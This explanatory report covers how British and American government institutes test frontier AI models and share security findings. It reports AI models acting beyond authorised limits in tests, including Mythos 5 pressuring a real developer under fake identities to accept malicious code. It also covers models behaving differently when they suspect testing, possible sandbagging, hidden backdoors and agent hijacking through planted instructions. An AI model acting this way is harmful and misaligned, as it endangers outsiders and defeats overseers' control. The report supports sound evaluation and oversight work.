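# How governments can independently test frontier AI models and share security information about them

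## What is tested, what is shared and why both need protection

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build them and test them before release. Since 2023 several governments have also wanted independent tests. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union has written evaluation duties into its AI Act. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU also compare methods in a network that AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and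 open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Testing reveals facts that other governments would want to know, for example that a model can plan a cyberattack or that a certain trick disables its safeguards. Governments can share these findings, along with reports of thefts and accidents. Both testing and sharing need protection because a tester who sees enough to judge a model also sees enough to do damage, and anyone who reads the findings may learn enough to do the same.

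### What an evaluation measures

In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks under controlled conditions and score what it does. To test for dangerous capabilities, they check whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or automate an attack on a computer network. To test safeguards, they try to get past the model's trained refusals and the separate filters, called classifiers, that block harmful prompts or answers. A technique that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Testers also examine a model's conduct, meaning whether it deceives its users, sabotages work or takes actions that its operators did not authorise.

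Scores from such tests are less reliable than they look because they depend on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples. When AISI raised a model's budget in a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do. Scores can also be too high. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, first put GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, but both examples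 come from the testers' own work.

A safeguard test has the same weakness. AISI's specialists built a custom harness to find a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. A tester who only typed prompts by hand might well have judged the same safeguards sound.

### How far the developer lets a tester in

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed published evaluation reports to find out what outsiders get to see. They describe a scale from black-box access (a tester can only send questions and read answers) through grey-box access (a tester has some view of the internals) to white-box access (a tester can inspect and change the model's inner workings). They treat time and information about the model as separate matters.

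Testers with the least access use the public interface as any customer would. They can find faults that a customer might encounter, but they learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, because a refusal and an inability can look the same from outside. Limits on the number of queries may also leave too few samples for reliable statistics. If testers have to wait for the public launch, their findings come too late to influence it.

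Safeguards-off access removes part of this problem. The developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests, or switches off the classifiers. Testers can then measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. OpenAI offered outside testers both kinds of access for GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Testers still see only outputs, though, and cannot try every input, so they can easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Stephen Casper and colleagues made this case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). In Hurel and colleagues' summary, the tester's choice of inputs biases the result, and explanations drawn from outputs alone can misidentify causes.

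The next step is to let testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, set up a situation in which high scores might lead to GPT-5.5 being withheld from release, to see whether it would deliberately underperform. It did not, which would have looked reassuring to testers who saw only its answers. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model thought it was being tested, and it found none in the comparison condition.

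Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary interface does not allow that kind of editing.

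A model's written reasoning can also leave things out, so deeper access includes activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces an answer. Anthropic's researchers examined them in Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that appeared in the text. Apollo wrote its post with AVERI, an auditing institute, and both would gain from wider access. The probes that read activations can also be wrong, but an eightfold gap is hard to dismiss.

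Two other grey-box tools are useful in practice. If testers can see the probability that a model gives to each possible next token, they can estimate its performance from fewer samples. If they can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), they can draw out abilities that safety training has suppressed. Token probabilities also let a skilled outsider infer the model's size and design, which are trade secrets.

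The deepest level of access is to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A tester with full access to them can trace how an answer arises, alter the model and retrain it towards any objective, but a thief with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods, which rely on this access, on a closed model. The evidence for their value therefore comes from models whose weights are public. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. One way to attempt this is confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing and can prove which program is running.

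Testers need developers' records to learn what went into the training data, what the company's own tests found, how its staff use the model and who monitors it, because probing the model cannot reveal these things. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR obtained such information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. That judgement depends on each company's monitoring as much as on its model. Testers who have these records still need deeper access to the model, because a backdoor may stay hidden from someone who has the entire training set but can only ask the model questions.

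The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the think tank IAPS counts even CAISI among the testers that lack the time and access for rigorous work. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer grey-box access with substantial information at little risk. They may be right, but they rely mostly on safeguards borrowed from other industries, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and on published accounts of access that may not match what companies do in private.

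### Five kinds of security information

Testing and running frontier AI models produce five kinds of information that could do harm if they reached the wrong people. The first party to learn of a problem is often not the one that most needs to know about it.

| Kind of information | Who usually holds it first | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The tester, or the developer if it ran the test | Whoever decides on release or use; other governments' testers |
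| Software vulnerability found by a model | Whoever was running the model | The software's maintainer, then its users and national cyber agencies |
| Safeguard failure | The tester or researcher who found it, or an attacker | The developer; other developers open to the same attack; governments |
| Theft of weights | Probably the developer or its hosting company, sometimes an intelligence service | Security services at home and in allied countries |
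| AI control incident (an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised) | Whoever was running the system, or the victim | Owners of affected systems; the developer; others running similar set-ups; governments |

Information about a software vulnerability naturally goes to the people who can repair it, and most of the danger ends once users install the repair. If model weights are stolen, however, the developer cannot recall the copy, so a warning mainly helps governments prepare for what the thief might do with it. Anyone who reads a description of a safeguard failure can use it to cause the same failure.

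The party holding information about an AI control incident may be the one it embarrasses most. In summer 2026 two outside testers, AISI and the security firm Irregular, discovered that OpenAI models under test had acted on the public internet beyond the bounds of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that August that it had to learn of this from the testers, and that AISI told it some days after detecting the activity.

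People have thought more carefully about who may see test results than about access to the other kinds of information. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed three tiers for biological test results: public, trusted experts only, and private. Canada's AI Safety Institute proposed a similar division between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED). But the developers would widen circulation only when they are highly confident that it is safe, while the Canadian institute would disclose by default and justify each exception. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the British and American institutes share some categories with the international network,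 withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

### What each side is afraid of

A developer that opens a model to outsiders takes a risk. Hurel and colleagues, whose Google-supported study excludes tests by government regulators, list seven dangers, including theft of the model, stolen login credentials and access that continues after the job ends. Testers who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer faces legal risks too, because a written finding that a model is dangerous could be used in a lawsuit or, if it reaches a government, in an enforcement case. These legal risks give companies a reason to keep testers' questions narrow.

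Governments also have secrets to protect when they test models. A good test of weapons knowledge contains weapons knowledge, and it reveals which threats a state worries about and how well it understands them. If a developer sees the questions, those questions may end up in a later model's training data, and a high score would then mean very little. Test results can also help a rival state by showing it which models are worth stealing and how to get past their safeguards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers and evaluators both need protection, and finds that current methods are particularly poor at protecting evaluators.

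Testers have to publish something, or nobody has grounds to believe them. How much they can publish depends on how independent they are, and "independent" can mean several things.

### Independent of whom?

An independent evaluation is, at a minimum, one done by people whom the developer neither employs nor directs. The developer may still pay them. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment that never depends on the result, and some decline it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but does accept model access and tokens from developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also uses the term "methodological independence", which a tester can have without any right to publish.

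Assessors find it hardest to stay independent of a developer when they publish their findings. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with assessors. Assessors need the company's written approval before they publish research, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews the research for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published after such a review. METR got better terms for its 2026 pilot, in which the four companies had no power to approve the final report. However, they could remove non-public details about themselves, or leave without public notice before approving the release of any such details, so a reader cannot tell whether another company joined and then left. METR also admits that its work relies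 on good relations with the companies, and that it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Independence from developers does not guarantee independence from governments. AISI and CAISI do not belong to any developer, but they work for states that may also buy the model, regulate its maker or want that maker to beat foreign competitors. In 2025 the American government refocused CAISI on national security, including assessing adversaries' AI systems. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose their ties to a model's developer or deployer. Such disclosure would cover a government that uses the model, but not one that only wants its own industry to win. A private group such as METR is more independent of the state but has less power to insist on access.

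Secrecy makes all these ties harder to judge. According to an Axios report discussed by the Cato Institute, the White House decided in August 2026 not to release its updated framework for voluntary testing. The criteria, the companies covered and the "trusted partners" with early access would all stay undisclosed. Cato, a libertarian think tank, objects that without this information the public cannot tell a sound approval from a political favour. It accepts secrecy for details that would help an attacker, but sees no excuse for hiding definitions and criteria.

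The Canadian institute would similarly have evaluators publish the purpose, method, model version, margins of error and conflicts of interest, and withhold hazardous data, jailbreak techniques and some of the test questions. This seems sensible, but it does not help much when the evidence itself is withheld. METR addressed this problem by stating at the start of its report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, though METR itself judged what was important.

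## Britain: testing by agreement, and access another government can delay

AISI can test a closed model only if the developer gives it access, which it has no legal power to require. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, according to The Indian Express, so the models that matter most to AISI come from American companies. AISI's access also depends on the American government, as became clear in 2026. In June, that government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days. In September, it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US had tested them.

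### How AISI works

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran it. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute was to focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, not on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The same release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the British economy grow. The government therefore wants help from a company whose models it tests, which is relevant when reading its test reports.

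Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He moved AISI to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, as the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* explains. AISI's findings can now reach the prime minister quickly. In November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, as The Straits Times' *Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports.

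AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of them formerly at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. To attract them, the government offers technical experts double the normal civil service salary and books the cost as research spending, an approach that Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, recommends to the European Commission. CAISI, the American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one.

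Its access rests on voluntary agreements. The government has signed and published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such memoranda usually record intentions and are not legally binding. In March 2026 an MP asked whether they contained specific, measurable deliverables. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that they were meant to support cooperation with industry and referred the MP to the published texts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

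In practice, the companies have given AISI a lot of access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with versions it never released to the public and internal security information. The researchers also had early safeguards and classifier data while they tried to get past the defences, and their findings influenced Anthropic's later defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This is grey-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

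Developers hear of AISI's findings early, while they can still act on them. The public learns of some findings from AISI's own posts and of others from system cards, the technical descriptions that developers publish with their models. AISI also combines results from many models in its Frontier AI Trends Report, which avoids policy recommendations. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the first edition, published in December 2025. The time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, but they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

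The government does not say which models AISI has at a given moment. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government gives no running commentary on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament. Developers presumably like this because it protects their release plans, but outsiders cannot tell whether AISI is testing a model or never received it.

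### From access to report: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected American companies so that they could repair important systems first. It also gave AISI access. A minister later told Parliament that AISI had worked with Anthropic on the model before deployment, according to Westminster Brief.

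AISI's main test was a simulated attack on a company's computer network, divided into 32 steps that the model had to complete without human help. A long chain is much harder than 32 separate puzzles, because a single failure that the model cannot work around ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and gets no second tries would finish the whole chain in only about 19% of attempts (0.95^32). Real agents can try another approach after a failure, so this is a simplification, but it explains why models can do well on individual hacking tasks long before any of them completes an attack.

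Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished at all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. With only ten attempts, a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% would fit that result at the usual 95% level of confidence, if the attempts were independent. This uncertainty hardly weakens the result as a warning, since even a 7% success rate is alarming and an attacker who fails can usually try again. It does make models hard to compare. If the next model finished in 5 of 10 attempts, AISI would have little reason to call it better. The score also depends on the token budget, and a test on a simulated network cannot show how a real company's defenders would cope.

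AISI published its results on Monday 13 April, within six days of Anthropic's announcement. It called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", as quoted in MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. Two days later the government wrote an open letter to British business leaders about the increased danger and what they should do. Farrell thinks few governments have reacted to an AI model so quickly. He also points out that AISI had no power to act on the result. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and AISI could not have forced it to do so if the company had preferred a public launch. AISI is not a regulator, although MLex's headline calls it one. In an April 2026 answer, also on Parallel Parliament, Narayan described its job as building evidence to inform the government's decisions.

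### When a test reached real people

Government testing can cause the kind of harm it is meant to study. On 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The AI agents being tested had taken actions on the live internet against people and organisations unconnected to the evaluation. AISI stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it and disclosed it on 4 August in its *Incident Report*.

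The testers had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and the models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the developer to accept it. The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the runs had started on 25 July, so AISI's one hour is measured from discovery, not from the agents' first unsanctioned action.

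AISI had deliberately made the test conditions permissive: the agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' classifiers were off. When a model is tested without safeguards, the test environment is the only barrier between it and everyone else. In its follow-up of 23 October, AISI (2026) accepted that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

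That means, first, a network that blocks outside connections unless the test needs them, and staff or software monitoring the run. AISI said it was building finer network controls and real-time monitoring into later evaluations, and it searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for anything it had missed. A site also needs to decide beforehand whom it will tell and how quickly, since OpenAI had to wait some days to hear about its own model. However, cutting the internet connection makes the test less realistic, and the model may detect the difference.

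AISI's researchers studied that last problem by replaying the episode in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would hurt real people. The researchers advise evaluators not to dismiss bad conduct just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This rule seems right to me, though testers still have to judge each case.

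Anthropic ran its own replays and published them the same day. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). On 28 September, AISI reported a related result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before the model's release in early September (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This time the whole test was simulated, so no outsider was at risk. Because the figures count completed attacks, some of the gap between the two models may come from Astra's greater skill rather than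 a greater readiness to break the rules.

### The June order against foreign users

AISI's trouble with access began before the July incident. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had received both models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

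On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood officials had heard of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on.

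Anthropic objected that the technique had found only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. The US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

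The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown analysed it in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The letter cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
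- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown doubts that either ground covers the order. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners everywhere, including British officials. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order struck down. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

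Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June he exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, DW reports. Fable 5 went back on general sale, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. AISI must have regained access to Mythos 5 within a few weeks, because it was running the model on 25 July. The EU had a similar experience. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

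### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had it. According to The Next Web, which had not independently confirmed the report, the *Financial Times* also said that no major model had bypassed the institute before. Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time beyond its launch announcement, which said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that the company was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

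Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in Parliament on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI brought both risks and solutions for national security, which did not answer the question. His officials said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

De Zoete was more direct in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had it. He also wrote that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint quotes him. That could be true even if AISI missed the model Britain most needed to know about.

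On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new ...". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

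If this really was a standing policy, it had not affected AISI much before, perhaps because American testers had always gone first and the wait had been too short to notice. The September request also differed from the June order in that nobody cited a statute for it and the companies could in principle have refused. But Anthropic had lost its two best models in a single afternoon three months earlier, so it had good reason to treat this as more than a request.

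The timing put several models in doubt. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the institute was working with the US government and the main developers, and that he was very confident it would be able to test the latest models.

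Narayan's statement did not settle whether OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed normal access, because Gemini 4 Argon comes from Google and Politico had reported a request only to the other two companies. AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna remained unconfirmed. The government does not normally list what it is testing, so AISI may have had some of them. Narayan sounded cautious about the future, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

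### Who should test first?

The American reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown software flaws gives whoever has it an advantage until someone repairs them. If American agencies get the model first, they can fix their own systems before anyone else learns how to attack them. Each additional test site is also another place from which a model could escape or be stolen. AISI's July incident would support that worry, although the official did not mention it to Politico. American testing had gone wrong too. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

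But this argument supports only a short delay. AISI has found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A head start loses most of its value once outsiders can get something similar. The argument is also weaker for a model already on public sale, because British testers and attackers can buy the same access as any other customer. AISI still loses access to the version without safeguards and the chance to report a weakness before launch.

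The British government has answered that "these risks do not stop at national borders", according to Business Standard. For example, the Australian government disclosed that same week that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. People in Britain will face the same models and attackers as people in America. That is a good reason to let Britain test models before they go on sale there, though it does not by itself entitle Britain to test on the same day as the US.

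A more practical argument against excluding AISI is that it finds vulnerabilities others miss. Transformer noted that the developers' published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. This is weak evidence, because companies choose what to publish and CAISI may report privately. Still, if AISI does find extra vulnerabilities, excluding it makes American users less safe too. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity than CAISI.

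The two governments can arrange access in roughly three ways. One is simultaneous access, much like what they had in the weeks before Fable 5's launch. This lets two teams check each other's results and gives the developer the most time to fix problems, but the home government gives up its head start and has to trust the other country's security.

With staged access, the home government gets the model first, for a fixed period, and its ally gets it next unless the home government gives a specific reason to wait longer. If the US took 10 business days and AISI then took the 20 that the EU's code envisages, a developer would have to finish its model six weeks before launch, which companies racing their competitors will not like. AISI could run a shorter, more limited evaluation, as it did with Mythos Preview, or start testing safeguards while the US finished the more sensitive work. A time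 limit would at least let AISI plan, and would make it clear when the US was refusing access rather than delaying it.

In September 2026 Britain had the third arrangement, access at the home government's discretion. This suits the US best, since officials can respond to each model as they see fit. Britain has no deadline, no published test to pass and nobody to appeal to. An ally in that position also has a reason to keep quiet about bad results, because it might lose access to the next model if it criticises this one. Nothing suggests that AISI has kept quiet, and its report on Astra came out four days after the news of the request. Staged access with a short time limit looks like the best of the three arrangements, because it meets the stated American concern without allowing an indefinite delay.

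The G7 countries had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme earlier in the year, according to Chatham House, but Britain still had no guaranteed access to new models. In November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked the companies to work with it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Other governments would gain much less from that offer if AISI could not get the newest models.

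Some critics want Britain to require testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing. Farrell would combine AISI's expertise with the EU's enforcement powers. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That might work for models like Claude Opus 5.5 if the companies valued the British market enough to comply. It would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to anyone in Britain.

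## The United States: agreements with developers and the interagency taskforce

The companies that make the most capable closed models are American, so the US government could require tests that Britain can only request. It has not done so, and no federal law requires developers to submit their models. CAISI gets access by agreement, much as AISI does. CAISI can, however, call on nuclear weapons laboratories and on the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. In 2026 the White House gave the security agencies the main role in deciding which models the government should see early, and much of the process is no longer public.

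### What the developers agreed to

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to a release quoted on longform.social. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Signs Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

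On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The main terms appear in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before and after release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the work can take place in classified settings. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released.

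According to the announcement, companies "frequently" give CAISI access to models with safeguards off, but it is unclear whether CAISI could insist on this if a company declined. The announcement also gives no minimum testing time and no rule on publication. NIST lists a clear understanding of the state of international AI competition among the purposes of the agreements, so CAISI is evaluating models from companies that its own government wants to win that competition.

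CAISI also uses tests made by other organisations. NIST's slides *Artificial Intelligence Update* (March 2026) list METR, the research institute RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio among its partners, along with more than 290 organisations in a research consortium. Such partnerships can give CAISI private benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that their makers have kept off the internet and so out of models' training data.

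### Why some tests need cleared staff

Private partners cannot supply all the knowledge that testing requires. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. An AI company therefore cannot write a serious nuclear weapons test on its own, and staff without security clearance could not judge whether a model's answers were right. Much of the relevant biology is public, but a test that puts the steps in order is itself sensitive. In cybersecurity, the best questions may draw on unpatched flaws or on methods that US intelligence agencies have seen foreign hackers use.

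The institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to bring in people who may handle such material. The founding members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
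- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. They develop test methods together, run joint risk assessments and try to break models' safeguards. CAISI chairs the taskforce. Agency experts pass their feedback through CAISI, which is also the companies' main point of contact with the government.

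This arrangement spares each developer from dealing with ten agencies, and each agency from negotiating its own access. But secrecy limits what the government can tell the developer. CAISI may be able to say that a model failed a test without showing the questions, which protects the test but means the engineers have to guess what to fix. If a model produced real weapons information, its answers might be classified too, and most of the people who built it would not be allowed to read them.

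### Testing without permission: DeepSeek and Kimi

None of these agreements covers Chinese developers, but CAISI can test many of their models without one. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse a test. The government can download the model and run it on its own computers, so the developer never sees the questions. The government also has white-box access, which lets it inspect the activations or retrain the model to see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. However, the government still lacks the developer's records and gets the model on the same day as everyone else.

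CAISI published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three of them (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model led on almost all the performance tests. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

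The security tests produced larger differences. In an agent hijacking test, evaluators give an AI agent an ordinary job, such as dealing with email, and hide hostile instructions in the material it has to read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

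The hijacking result is the more useful of the two, because it concerns honest users who could lose their passwords when they put the model to work. A buyer can learn something about default behaviour from the jailbreak figures, but little about determined attackers. Anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals out of it, so even a model that complied with only 8% of requests would not delay such people for long. That applies to gpt-oss too, since OpenAI published its weights. Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominates, and the comparison does flatter the companies with which CAISI has agreements. The numbers may well be right, but a body with less at stake would have been better suited to make the comparison.

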